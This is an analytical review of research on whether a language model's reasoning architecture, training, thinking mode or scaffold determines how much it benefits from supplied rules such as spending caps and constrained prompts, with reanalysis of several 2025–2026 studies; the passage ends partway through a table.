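# Does a Language Model's Reasoning Architecture Determine How Much It Relies on Supplied Rules?

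## What it means for a model to rely on supplied rules

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A developer can turn one into an agent, a system that acts, by connecting its replies to other software. In a simple ordering agent, the software shows the model the sales, stock and money left each week, the model replies with an order, and the software sends it to a supplier. Suppose the shelves are empty, customers are waiting, and the developer's instructions include a rule never to spend more than $5,000 in a week. If the agent orders $5,000 worth, nobody can tell from the order alone whether the rule stopped the model from ordering more, perhaps $12,000 worth, or whether it would have ordered about $5,000 worth anyway.

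The order also doesn't show whether the rule was a good one. An order for $12,000 might have been panic, or it might have been an appropriate response to the shortage. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) assumed panic in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, where they gave simulated ordering agents a fixed budget to limit panic buying after a stockout. Developers supply many rules of this kind to models that buy, price, bet and classify. Some models may need them more than others, and a natural guess is that the difference comes from a model's "reasoning architecture". Both "need" and "reasoning architecture" are vague terms.

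### Advice, limits and filters

Engineers often call a rule like the spending cap a guardrail. In discussions of AI safety, the same word usually means a filter on what a model may output, such as one that stops it from explaining how to build a weapon or leaking someone's medical records. A strategic guardrail concerns how to choose well among permissible options, and it may be a budget cap, a checklist or a betting formula. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, uses the word in this strategic sense for a prompt that orders a model to solve arithmetic problems using only the numbers given and no outside common sense. "Supplied rule" is a plainer name for any instruction from outside the model about how to decide.

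Much of what a developer writes in a prompt falls outside that definition because it describes how the agent's world works, which the agent has to know before it can decide anything. For example, "deliveries take two weeks" is a fact about the world, while "keep two weeks of stock in reserve" is a supplied rule. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a test in which language models run firms in a simulated economy, gives every agent facts about its world, in the form of the simulation's rules, but no strategy advice.

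The spending cap can be written in the prompt as an advisory rule, which the model can ignore, or built into the surrounding software as an enforced limit, which blocks or changes any order above the cap. Long and colleagues enforced their cap. *Market-Bench* (2026), a simulated market, also enforces one: its software compares each model's bids with its budget and rejects those that overspend. Every action that goes through under an enforced limit complies with it, so a good result is evidence about the limit and only weak evidence of whether the model would have respected a written rule. A count of how often the software had to step in would be better evidence of that.

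### What "reasoning architecture" can mean

People use "reasoning architecture" to mean at least four things. The narrowest is network architecture, the design of the neural network. Most language models are transformers. To produce each new word (strictly a token, which is a word or a piece of one), a transformer draws directly on all the earlier words in its input. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. Either kind can be dense, using the whole network for every word, or a mixture of experts, which sends each word through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. It is not obvious why any of these differences should make a model more or less likely to keep to a spending cap. A fixed-size summary might lose a rule that appeared only at the start of a very long run, but this is a conjecture, and it concerns the model's memory more than its judgement.

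It is easier to see how training could affect a model's reliance on supplied rules. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it on examples of requests and good replies, and often on human ratings of its answers, which rewards doing what the prompt asks. For some models, they add reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces any method that produces correct answers. Two identical networks trained differently could therefore treat rules quite differently. Khan suspects that human ratings tune models to the plain requests ordinary people write, making a formal list of prohibitions unfamiliar to them.

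Thinking is the intermediate text that a model generates before it answers or acts. A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to do this, usually at length. A model trained to think may not always do so, because some models let a user switch thinking off without changing anything else.

The fourth meaning is the scaffold, or harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a model into an agent. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, count routing logic, prompt templates, verification checks, memory and tool use among its parts. In *CoffeeBench*, the scaffold is a computer terminal where the model writes a short note and one command, then reads the output. Scaffolds complicate the present question because a supplied rule is itself part of the scaffold, so comparing a fully scaffolded agent with a bare model changes much more than the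 rule.

Scale is a fifth factor, and it tends to change along with the others, though it isn't a kind of architecture. Researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Larger models generally get more training data and computing power too. Parameter counts can be ambiguous because some models use only part of their parameters at a time. One mixture-of-experts model in Google's Gemma 4 family has 25.2 billion parameters but uses 3.8 billion of them on any given word.

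*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes dense and mixture-of-experts models, sizes from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, and a thinking mode. A researcher can vary thinking alone by running one Gemma model with it on and then off, but comparing a dense Gemma with a mixture-of-experts Gemma almost unavoidably changes the size as well as the design.

Leading commercial models don't allow such a clean comparison. A model from OpenAI and a model from Google differ in training, scale, how they think, very probably network design, and, when people use them through their makers' own products, scaffold as well. Outsiders cannot even list the differences. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, including a detailed description of the model's architecture. It notes that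 designs have moved away from the plain transformer, so the label "transformer" now conveys less than it did. Stanford CRFM's public summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), names six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Google's score is for Gemini 2.5, its flagship at the time, although it publishes a good deal about Gemma. So if two generations of an OpenAI model respond differently to the same rule, nobody outside the company can attribute the difference to the network.

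### A model's own judgement

When we say that a model relies on a rule, we are comparing it with the same model deciding without one. Many people call the decision made without a rule the model's intuition. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using that term. It cites Geoffrey Hinton's remark, in a Nobel lecture, that AI is better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning, and it likens next-word prediction to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast, automatic side of human thought. It also warns that these terms are metaphors and imply nothing about mental states in a machine.

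The metaphor suits a reasoning model badly. When the shelves are empty and the prompt sets no spending cap, such a model may write pages before it orders anything, forecasting demand, counting the deliveries already on the way and weighing the cost of a lost customer. It may even set its own spending cap. All of that is still its own judgement, since nobody supplied the rule. "Own judgement" is the better term because it applies however long the model deliberates.

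Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models in strategic games and found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better choices. Some models reasoned by maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while others formed a belief about the opponent and responded to that. A model that habitually uses maximin already follows a cautious rule, in effect, so a supplied cap may change its choices little.

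### Uplift, adherence and conflict-following

"Relying on a rule" can mean needing the rule to do well or deferring to it when deciding, and the two have to be measured differently.

Uplift measures how much a model needs the supplied rule. It is the model's score on a task with the rule minus its score on the same task without it. Adherence is the share of decisions that match what the rule prescribes. It can overstate deference because it includes decisions the model would have made anyway. Conflict-following excludes those decisions. It is the share of cases in which the model follows the rule, out of those where it would have decided otherwise without it.

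Adherence and conflict-following can differ widely. Suppose a model places 100 orders with no spending cap in its prompt and stays under $5,000 in 90 of them. With a $5,000 cap in the prompt, it stays under in those 90 and two more. Adherence is 92%, which looks like obedience, but conflict-following is only 20%, because the cap changed the outcome in two of the ten orders that weren't already under $5,000.

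How often a model follows supplied rules can also differ from how much it benefits from them. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, trained a model to run a simulated wholesaler's buying desk and compared it with the untrained version under identical written instructions. The trained model kept more consistently to its commitments to protect customers from short deliveries, but the gain in profit remained uncertain. Following rules can even make answers worse. Khan found that a capable model got easy problems wrong because, under the ban on common sense, it read everyday phrases too literally. A model can also benefit greatly from a rule it rarely follows. If it ignores the spending cap nine times with little loss and obeys it the one time it was about to place a ruinous order, conflict-following is 10% and the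 uplift is large.

Uplift can also mislead, because a model with few errors has little to gain. The gap between a model's unaided score and the best attainable score is its headroom. Qian and colleagues measure it as one minus the model's accuracy without a scaffold. Two invented models on a test with a maximum score of 100 illustrate why headroom matters.

| | Score alone | Score with rules | Uplift | Headroom | Uplift ÷ headroom |
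|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 75 | +15 | 40 | 15/40 = 0.375 |
| Model B | 90 | 89 | −1 | 10 | −1/10 = −0.10 |

By raw uplift, A relies heavily on the rules and B looks independent of them, but B could not have gained more than 10 points however much it deferred to the rules. Dividing uplift by headroom makes the two comparable. With the rules, A gained 37.5% of the marks it had been missing, while B lost the equivalent of a tenth of its own missing marks. B's figure is unreliable because, on a test of 100 one-mark questions, it reflects a net change of one answer. The ratio also becomes more sensitive to such changes as a model's score nears the maximum.

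Neither version of the number shows that B disregarded the rules. B may have applied them to every question, correcting four wrong answers and spoiling five right ones, which would also lower its score from 90 to 89. It may have ignored them and lost a point by chance. On a harder test where B scored 60 without the rules, they might help it as much as they helped A. In all of these cases, a high score without the rules could be mistaken for independence from them. Distinguishing the cases would require examining individual decisions or using a harder task.

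### Four rival hypotheses

Khan proposes that a rule that keeps a middling model from making a common mistake restricts a more capable one, like handcuffs, because the better model has already learned sounder habits than the rule can express. If so, the uplift from rules should shrink as models improve and eventually turn negative, on hard tasks as well as easy ones.

Qian and colleagues instead tie the benefit to headroom, meaning that outside structure helps wherever a model still makes errors that the structure can correct. In their account, the choice of model matters mainly because some models make more of these errors than others. Like Khan, they expect harm near the ceiling, where extra instructions mostly disturb answers that were already right. The two hypotheses therefore predict much the same thing on easy tasks. They differ on tasks that a strong model still does badly, where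 Khan's hypothesis predicts that the rules will hinder the model and the headroom hypothesis predicts that they will help, provided they address the errors it actually makes.

Another possibility is that rules work as insurance. Long and colleagues argue that guardrails help mainly by preventing very costly actions when an agent's reasoning or forecasts fail, and that they do not make the agent inherently better at the underlying problem. A short trial can easily miss this benefit. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each week of placing an order that loses $50,000, and a cap prevents the loss but costs $200 in every other week. Over 100 weeks with one such order, the cap saves $50,000 and costs $19,800. Yet a 20-week trial has about an 82% chance of containing no such order, in which case it would show only the cap's cost.

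Finally, training can teach a model the rule. Long and colleagues report that further reinforcement learning on the supply-chain task reduced extreme outcomes, as guardrails did, and Bansal and colleagues' trained buyer kept its commitments more consistently under unchanged instructions. If this hypothesis is right, a written rule should add less after such training than before it. This makes the measurement hard to interpret, because a model that has learned a spending cap will do no better when reminded of it. Under the definitions above, it is using its own judgement, even though that judgement now includes the rule.

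Model B's drop from 90 to 89 is compatible with all four explanations. The model may no longer need the rules, or it may make too few errors for them to correct. The test may have contained none of the rare disasters the rules were meant to prevent, or B's developer may have already trained the same rules into it.

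## Arithmetic rules given to three generations of OpenAI models

Khan's idea that rules become handcuffs for stronger models comes from an experiment on school arithmetic. Three OpenAI models (gpt-4o-mini, the more capable gpt-4o and the newer gpt-5) attempted word problems from GSM8K, a widely used test whose problems typically take two to eight steps. Each model attempted the same problems under three prompts, so only the prompt varied within each model.

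### The three prompts

One prompt contained only the question. Another instructed the model to think step by step, give its reasoning and then state the answer clearly, but didn't restrict how it reasoned. The last, which Khan calls Sculpting, described the model as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and listed four rules. The model had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid common sense and real-world knowledge, show all its arithmetic step by step, and write "Final Answer:" before its result. If a problem mentioned cookies, the model was to treat them only as things to count.

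Compared with the bare question, Sculpting adds a role, a ban on outside knowledge, a request to work in steps and a label for the answer. The step-by-step prompt also asks for work in steps, so it is the fairer baseline for testing the ban. Khan wrote the rules to prevent particular mistakes that less capable models had made in preliminary runs. Such rules would probably suit weaker models best, even if stronger models had no general difficulty with rules.

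The label matters because Khan's marking program looked first for "Final Answer:", then for an answer in a typeset box, and otherwise took the last number in the reply. An earlier version that always took the last number had misread about 15% of replies in a small trial. For example, it would record "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. Only Sculpting required the label, so the program was more likely to misread replies to the other prompts, and some of Sculpting's advantage may come from tidier formatting. Khan's published breakdown of errors contains no misread answers under the step-by-step prompt, but it omits the question-only prompt.

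### From guardrail to handcuff

| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Sculpting | Sculpting minus question only | Sculpting minus step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% | +7 | +2 |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% | +9 | +4 |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% | 0 | −2 |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% | 0 | −2.4 |

Khan had expected the benefit of Sculpting to persist or grow with more capable models. When gpt-5 did worse with Sculpting than with the step-by-step prompt on the first 100 problems, Khan ran it on nearly the whole test to check the result, which held. Khan calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion". Khan ran only gpt-5 on this larger set, so gpt-4o's 97% and gpt-5's 94% under Sculpting come from different sets of problems and aren't comparable.

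Khan's explanation is that gpt-4o reasons well but applies common sense at the wrong moments. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of her guests won't turn up. She has invited 16 people and the bags cost $2 each, so she needs 12 bags and spends $24. Under the step-by-step prompt, gpt-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and got 9 bags and $18. Sculpting's rules prevented this error, and gpt-4o multiplied 0.75 by 16 and got the problem right.

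The main example of a handcuff is a problem about the ages of phones. Suzy's phone is 1 year old, Ben's is "two times older" than Suzy's, and Brandon's is "four times older" than Ben's. Most people take "two times older" to mean twice as old, which makes Ben's phone 2 and Brandon's 8. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-5 answered 8. Under Sculpting, it interpreted the phrase as older *by* two times Suzy's age, which makes Ben's phone 3, and it got the final answer wrong. In Khan's view, gpt-5 handles everyday English well enough that it doesn't need a ban on common sense, and the ban kept it from using that ability.

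### How much the scores support

Whether the rules hurt gpt-5 depends on the comparison. With the rules, it solved 1,238 of 1,317 problems, which was 31 fewer than with the step-by-step prompt but the same number as with the bare question. Since the uplift over the bare question was zero rather than negative, "handcuffs" is a strong word for the rules' effect. The rules might still have done some harm, because they also ask for step-by-step work, which helped gpt-5 when it was the only request, and the ban may have cancelled that gain. Any marking errors would also have affected the bare-question results more, making the rules look better than they were.

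Sculpting's benefit to gpt-4o is less certain than its harm to gpt-5. gpt-4o solved four more of the 100 problems with Sculpting than with the step-by-step prompt. Because both prompts were tested on the same problems, only those solved with one prompt but not the other are evidence of a difference. The evidence for Sculpting would be strongest if there were exactly four such problems, all solved with Sculpting. Even then, the two-sided p-value would be 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, because four coin tosses come out all heads or all tails one time in eight. The two-problem gap on gpt-4o-mini is even weaker evidence.

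Sculpting's nine-problem lead over the bare question on gpt-4o is better supported. The bare question produced 12 errors and Sculpting 3, and an exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.035, depending on how those errors overlapped. So the combination of role, ban, steps and label probably did help gpt-4o. But the step-by-step prompt alone accounts for five of the nine problems, and the data cannot show that the ban accounts for the other four.

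The 31-problem gap on gpt-5 is less likely to be due to chance. Sculpting led to 79 errors and the step-by-step prompt to 48. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the z-score is about 2.8, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 200. A paired test would give nearly as strong a result even if the two prompts never failed on the same problem. We can reasonably conclude that this set of rules was a worse prompt for gpt-5 than simply asking it to think step by step.

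Khan asked each question once under each prompt, and gives this as the reason for reporting no confidence intervals. Single answers are enough to calculate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems, as above, but not to estimate how often gpt-5 would change its answer if asked again.

Even if every score is accurate, the experiment can't show which difference between the models caused the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5* model page describes gpt-5 as a reasoning model with adjustable effort, whereas gpt-4o doesn't produce reasoning before its answer unless prompted to. The two also differ in training and very probably in size and network design. Khan treats them as steps on a single scale of capability and acknowledges that the result may be specific to OpenAI's training, since the experiment included no other company's models.

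GSM8K also can't settle the matter because it is too easy for gpt-5, and the headroom explanation predicts little benefit from rules on a test where the model makes few mistakes. Khan recommends constrained prompts for a model that scores below 90% on a trial set, simple prompts for one that scores above 95%, and testing both in between. This advice fits the headroom explanation rather well, because it depends on how many errors a model makes on a particular task, and the same model could score below 90% on one task and above 95% on another.

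### Problems with the examples and the model version

Several of the worked examples fail to show why the scores moved. Khan discusses four problems to illustrate the guardrail on gpt-4o. In two, about sprints and motorway traffic, the step-by-step prompt also led to the right answer. The gift-bag problem is sound.

The remaining problem is to find the sixth term of the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next difference is 5 and the next term is 17. Under the step-by-step prompt, gpt-4o answered 17, and Khan marked it wrong. Khan's answer, 18, comes from the rule stated in the problem, that each term is the previous term plus its own position. That rule doesn't produce the sequence, because it would make the second term 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 3. If positions start from zero, the rule does fit, but it then also gives 17. Changing the answer key for this problem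 would move gpt-4o from 93 against 97 to 94 against 96, halving the gap that is supposed to show the guardrail's effect.

The phone example has a different fault. In the reasoning that Khan prints, gpt-5 calculates the age of Brandon's phone as 3 + 4 × 3 = 15, then begins to recalculate and breaks off, yet Khan gives its answer as 12. The wording of the original GSM8K question may explain this. There, Brandon's phone is "four times as old as" Ben's, and only Ben's is "two times older", so the overly literal reading makes Ben's phone 3 and Brandon's 4 × 3 = 12. So gpt-5 may well have made the mistake that Khan describes, but on the original question. If so, the printed question and reasoning are not an accurate record of what happened.

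A third inconsistency involves a problem in which a lemonade stand sells 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under Sculpting, gpt-5 declined to give a total because "the same price" might have meant the same takings. Khan calls this a rejection of reasonable inference. Yet the paper's count of errors by type lists no gpt-5 errors of that kind under Sculpting and one under the step-by-step prompt, the reverse of the example. These inconsistencies make the examples weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, though they don't show that the totals are wrong.

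It is also unclear which model Khan tested. The paper names the version as gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, but OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers ten months after that date, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and the only dated version on its model page is from August 7, 2025. Khan also reports setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero for every run, but a request to gpt-5 that sets a temperature returns an error, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* and *Using GPT-5.4*.

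The simplest explanation is that the paper misdescribes its settings. If gpt-5 ran with its default randomness, its answers would have varied between runs, which makes asking each question only once a more serious weakness. Khan also doesn't state which of gpt-5's four reasoning effort levels the run used, so another researcher could not reproduce it exactly.

### A similar prompt on models from three companies

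Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025), in *Humains-Junior*, tested one prompt on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used FACTS Grounding, in which a model answers questions about a document and three language models judge whether the answers keep to it. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the models tested, so each helped to mark its own answers. Every model already had an instruction to use only the document. The added prompt, called Exoskeleton Reasoning, told the model to analyse the question and the document before answering, compare what it already knew with what the document established, and follow the document where the two conflicted. It also included worked examples. The scores below come from the first 100 questions.

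| Model | Without the added prompt | With it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 85.3% | +11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 93.3% | +5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.7% | 81.3% | +2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | 74.0% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 62.3% | −5.0 |

Stronger models did not consistently benefit less from rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5 points even though it is a reasoning model and had the highest starting score. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the five, lost 5 points. It had gained from a list of rules in Khan's experiment, so the same model can respond in opposite ways to different rules on different tasks.

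Yaron and colleagues call the effect "architecture-dependent", but they compared whole commercial models, which also differ in training, size and much else. The prompts differed too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received three worked examples because they didn't follow the procedure reliably with fewer, while the stated policy was to give every other model one. GPT-4o, which made the largest gain, therefore had more help than most of the others.

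The gain of 11.8 points is doubtful. With three judges and 100 questions, each score should be a whole number of verdicts out of 300, and GPT-4o's 73.5% is the only figure in the table that isn't. It matches the 73.53% that GPT-4o scored on a run of 500 questions. Yaron and colleagues say GPT-4o also scored 73.5% on the first 100, but elsewhere they give 78% for those questions, from an earlier evaluation that may have used different judges. With 78% as the baseline, the gain would be 7.3 points.

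Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss of 0.3 points amounts to one verdict out of 300. GPT-4o-mini's result changed sign each time the sample grew, from +3.3 points on 10 questions to −6.6 on 20, +10.0 on 50 and −5.0 on 100. These samples are too small to rank models reliably by how much they benefit from a prompt.

The paper's better evidence comes from a different experiment, which changed a model's training but not its architecture. Yaron and colleagues further trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, on customer-service conversations in which other models had used the same kind of procedure. They then tested the original and retrained versions on 500 questions. Without the added prompt, both scored 55.0%. With it, the original scored 58.5%, a gain that could be chance (p = 0.08), and the retrained version scored 72.7%. The further training thus increased the gain from the prompt from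 3.5 points to 17.7.

This result bears on the hypothesis that training can teach a model the rule. If the retrained model had fully learned the procedure, it would have done better without the prompt, and the prompt would have added little. It seems instead to have learned to carry out the procedure when asked, which made it more dependent on the prompt than before. One small model, retrained and tested by its developer, is limited evidence for a general conclusion. Still, training clearly changed this model's reliance on supplied instructions, and network architecture could not have been the cause.

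### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI's own advice has moved at least partly in the direction Khan predicted. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the outcome and leave the method to the model. It explains that developers used to spell out the method in detail because earlier models strayed more easily. It warns that such detail can distract GPT-5.5, keep it from considering other methods, or make its answers mechanical.

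This guidance deserves some weight because OpenAI has wide experience of its own models, but it is not a controlled result. The guides contain no scores for the same model with long and short prompts, and they don't separate the effects of training, size and thinking. The advice also doesn't exactly match Khan's results. OpenAI warns against prescribing a sequence of steps, whereas in Khan's experiment the harm appeared under a ban on outside knowledge, and a general request to work in steps helped gpt-5.

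OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* also leaves much for the developer to specify, including success criteria, constraints, permitted side effects, standards of evidence and when to stop. OpenAI recommends keeping words like "always" and "never" for requirements without exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. For matters of judgement it prefers "decision rules". One sample, a supplied rule much like a spending cap, tells the model to start with a single broad search and search again only under listed conditions, such as when a required fact is missing. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly, which would increase both the benefit of a well-chosen rule and the harm from a careless one.

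For GPT-5.4, OpenAI suggested that developers start with the smallest prompt that passes their own tests and add instructions only to fix failures they have measured. This is close to a test of uplift, and it doesn't assume that stronger models need fewer rules.

*Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's current guide, covers the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It advises developers to state the outcome they want and which decisions need the user's input, and to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", because Astra is already concise. But it also includes several long blocks of sample instructions for behaviour that OpenAI has seen in these models. For example, Astra may propose a next step and wait for approval when a user's intent is unclear. With the sample instructions, it should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and continue, and stop for a short list of reasons, such as an irreversible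 or destructive next action. Other blocks cover when to reuse existing code and when to write a new test.

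## Scaffolds that strong models build for weaker ones

People wrote the rules in the arithmetic and document experiments, but Qian and colleagues had language models write rules for other models to use. Their results are the main evidence for the headroom hypothesis, that rules help where they can correct a model's remaining errors.

In each run, a "builder" model received 195 sample questions with answers, a program for calling a "target" model, and instructions to raise the target's score. The builder could write a scaffold of prompts, ordinary code or both, test it on the samples, study the failures and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. The eight builders were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Codex 5.3 and the small GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and xAI's Grok 0.1.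 There were only two targets, GPT-5.4-mini (57 runs) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (15 runs).

The questions came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. BigToM has two-option questions that depend on whether a character saw something change. Hi-ToM has questions about nested beliefs (where does Anna think Ben thinks the keys are?) and adds deception. MMToM-QA questions are about which of two goals or beliefs is likelier, given what a person has done, and MuMA-ToM questions are about several people interacting.

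Every scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score over the four tests. The model scored 48.8% unaided, 76.3% on average with a scaffold and 91.2% with the best one. The gain depended heavily on which model built the scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 87.5% with GPT-5.5's scaffolds but only 56.3% with Grok 0.1's. When Opus 4.7 was the builder, raising its reasoning effort from low to extra-high increased GPT-5.4-mini's score from 71.1% to 85.6%. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning effort because the builder's network and training stay the same, but it does so for the model that writes the rules, not the one that uses them.

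Some models also benefited from scaffolds they built themselves. GPT-5.4-mini gained about 19 points this way, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got its best score, 93.9%, with its own scaffold. So part of the benefit comes from letting a model study some examples and settle on a procedure in advance.

### What the scaffolds contained

Nearly all the scaffolds used routing, in which code recognises which test a question comes from and sends it to a procedure designed for that test. About half used structured extraction, which turns a story into an orderly record of details, such as who saw what and where each object is, before answering. Most had negation rules to catch questions that ask for the *least* likely option. These may have corrected a systematic mistake, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 41% on MMToM-QA unaided, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

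Qian and colleagues compared the average score of runs that used each technique with that of runs that didn't, for GPT-5.4-mini only.

| Technique | Runs with | Runs without | Score with | Score without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation rules | 45 | 12 | 78.2% | 69.3% | +9.0 |
| Structured extraction | 29 | 28 | 79.0% | 73.6% | +5.5 |
| Worked examples | 12 | 45 | 79.6% | 75.5% | +4.2 |
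| Routing by test | 54 | 3 | 76.5% | 73.2% | +3.3 |
| Code that solves questions | 31 | 26 | 77.5% | 75.0% | +2.6 |
| Forced step-by-step reasoning | 45 | 12 | 76.5% | 75.8% | +0.7 |
| Checking pass | 7 | 50 | 67.9% | 77.5% | −9.7 |

The figure for routing is nearly worthless because only three runs went without it, and Qian and colleagues mark it as unreliable. The penalty for a checking pass is based on seven runs. Extraction has the most even split between runs with and without it. None of these differences cleanly measures a technique's effect, because the builders chose their own techniques, and a builder that included negation rules probably did other things well too.

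Many of these scaffolds answered questions for the target model as well as advising it. In the runs that recorded where each answer came from, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of BigToM questions and 36% of MuMA-ToM questions without the target. Runs where they answered a larger share tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, code built by Opus 4.7 answered every question and scored 87.9%. The target, GPT-5.4-mini, contributed nothing to that score, so the run isn't evidence of how it responds to rules.

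### Headroom and its confounds

Five builders wrote scaffolds for both targets. The table gives their average results, with each change also divided by headroom.

| Test | Target | Unaided | With scaffold | Change (points) | Change ÷ headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | GPT-5.4-mini | 50% | 89% | +39 | 0.78 |
| BigToM | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% | 92% | +42 | 0.82 |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 73% | +16 | 0.37 |
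| Hi-ToM | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 77% | −4 | −0.22 |
| MMToM-QA | GPT-5.4-mini | 41% | 70% | +28 | 0.48 |
| MMToM-QA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75% | 84% | +9 | 0.36 |
| MuMA-ToM | GPT-5.4-mini | 47% | 71% | +24 | 0.45 |
| MuMA-ToM | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | −2 | about −1 |

Across builders, tests and targets, uplift had a correlation of 0.75 with headroom, the target's room to improve. Qian and colleagues conclude that a target's headroom matters more than which model it is.

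Some of that correlation is built in, because uplift and headroom are both calculated by subtracting the unaided score, so a low unaided score raises both. If a scaffold's code answered every question itself and got 85% right with any model, its uplift would always be exactly 15 points less than the headroom. The correlation would be perfect even though the models played no part. Real scaffolds fell somewhere between this extreme and pure advice. The 40 data points also contain only eight different unaided scores, one for each target on each test.

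BigToM is the only test on which the two targets started level, and they gained about the same, as the headroom hypothesis predicts. But they would also gain about the same if code answered most of the questions. Unaided, both models did no better than guessing, which is odd because Gemini scored 98% on MuMA-ToM. In six of Gemini's 15 runs, the builder left BigToM to the model itself, and at least five of those runs scored 87% or more. Gemini could evidently answer the questions, so with the plain prompt it either didn't give the right answers or they weren't recorded. Its low unaided score matters because BigToM accounts for 96% of its average gain. On the other three tests together, Gemini gained about one point.

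The Hi-ToM results are harder to reconcile with a simple headroom rule. Gemini could have gained 18 points but lost four. The most likely reason is that the procedures weren't good enough, because the two targets scored 73% and 77% with scaffolds, while Gemini without a scaffold scored 82%. A procedure helps when it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces, and headroom is only the amount a perfect procedure could add. Qian and colleagues allow for this by referring to *correctable* errors, but nobody can count those before trying the rules.

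They also warn that scaffolds can disturb answers a strong model would have got right. Averaged over repeated runs, Gemini scored lower with a scaffold than without one in nine of 20 combinations of builder and test, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in none. Eight of the nine were on Hi-ToM or MuMA-ToM, Gemini's two best tests. The damage is avoidable, however. The best scaffold for Gemini corrected 772 answers and spoiled 63, about 2% of those it had right. The best one for GPT-5.4-mini corrected 1,717 and spoiled 105, about 5%, so good scaffolds did not disturb the stronger model more than the weaker one.

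The design can't separate the effect of headroom from the effects of scale or training. The two targets come from different companies and differ in training, unaided score, and probably size and network design. The rules also differed, because each builder wrote a new scaffold for each target and more often left questions to Gemini's judgement.

One comparison gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini the same human-designed harness, UserHarness, which reconstructs what each character has seen and believes. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 48.8% to 93.9% and Gemini from 76.1% to 94.1%, so the gap between them shrank from 27.3 points to 0.2. That fits the headroom hypothesis, but it would also happen if the harness did most of the reasoning. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give one fixed set of advisory rules to several sizes of one model family, all trained the same way, and use tests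 where a larger model sometimes scores no higher than a smaller one without the rules.

### Earlier results from small open models

An earlier study, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025), came closer to varying model size. It tested four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, now far behind the frontier, on four games from the SmartPlay collection. In Bandit, the player must find the better-paying of two slot machines; in Rock Paper Scissors, play against an opponent with a bias; in Tower of Hanoi, move three disks between rods; and in Messenger, carry a message past an enemy.

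Each model first played with only the game's manual and history, then with added guidance. Under Reflection, the model commented on its own play after every move. The Oracle added rules of thumb, which the model wrote after the first game and then changed one at a time, keeping a change only if the score rose. The Planner instead looked up to three moves ahead and recommended a move, which the agent followed. This guidance is a borderline case of a supplied rule, because the model wrote the advice but the scaffold required it and fed it back to the model.

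The table shows the median of three runs without guidance, then the median with Reflection and the Planner. The lowest and highest runs are in brackets. Higher values are better.

| Model | Bandit | Rock Paper Scissors | Hanoi | Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 40.35 → 34 (30 to 35) | 17.15 → 17 (15 to 28) | 0.2 → 1 (0 to 2) | −0.15 → 0 (0 to 0) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 34.2 → 27 (23 to 28) | 16.5 → 11 (10 to 33) | 0 → 1 (0 to 1) | −0.2 → 1 (−1 to 1) |
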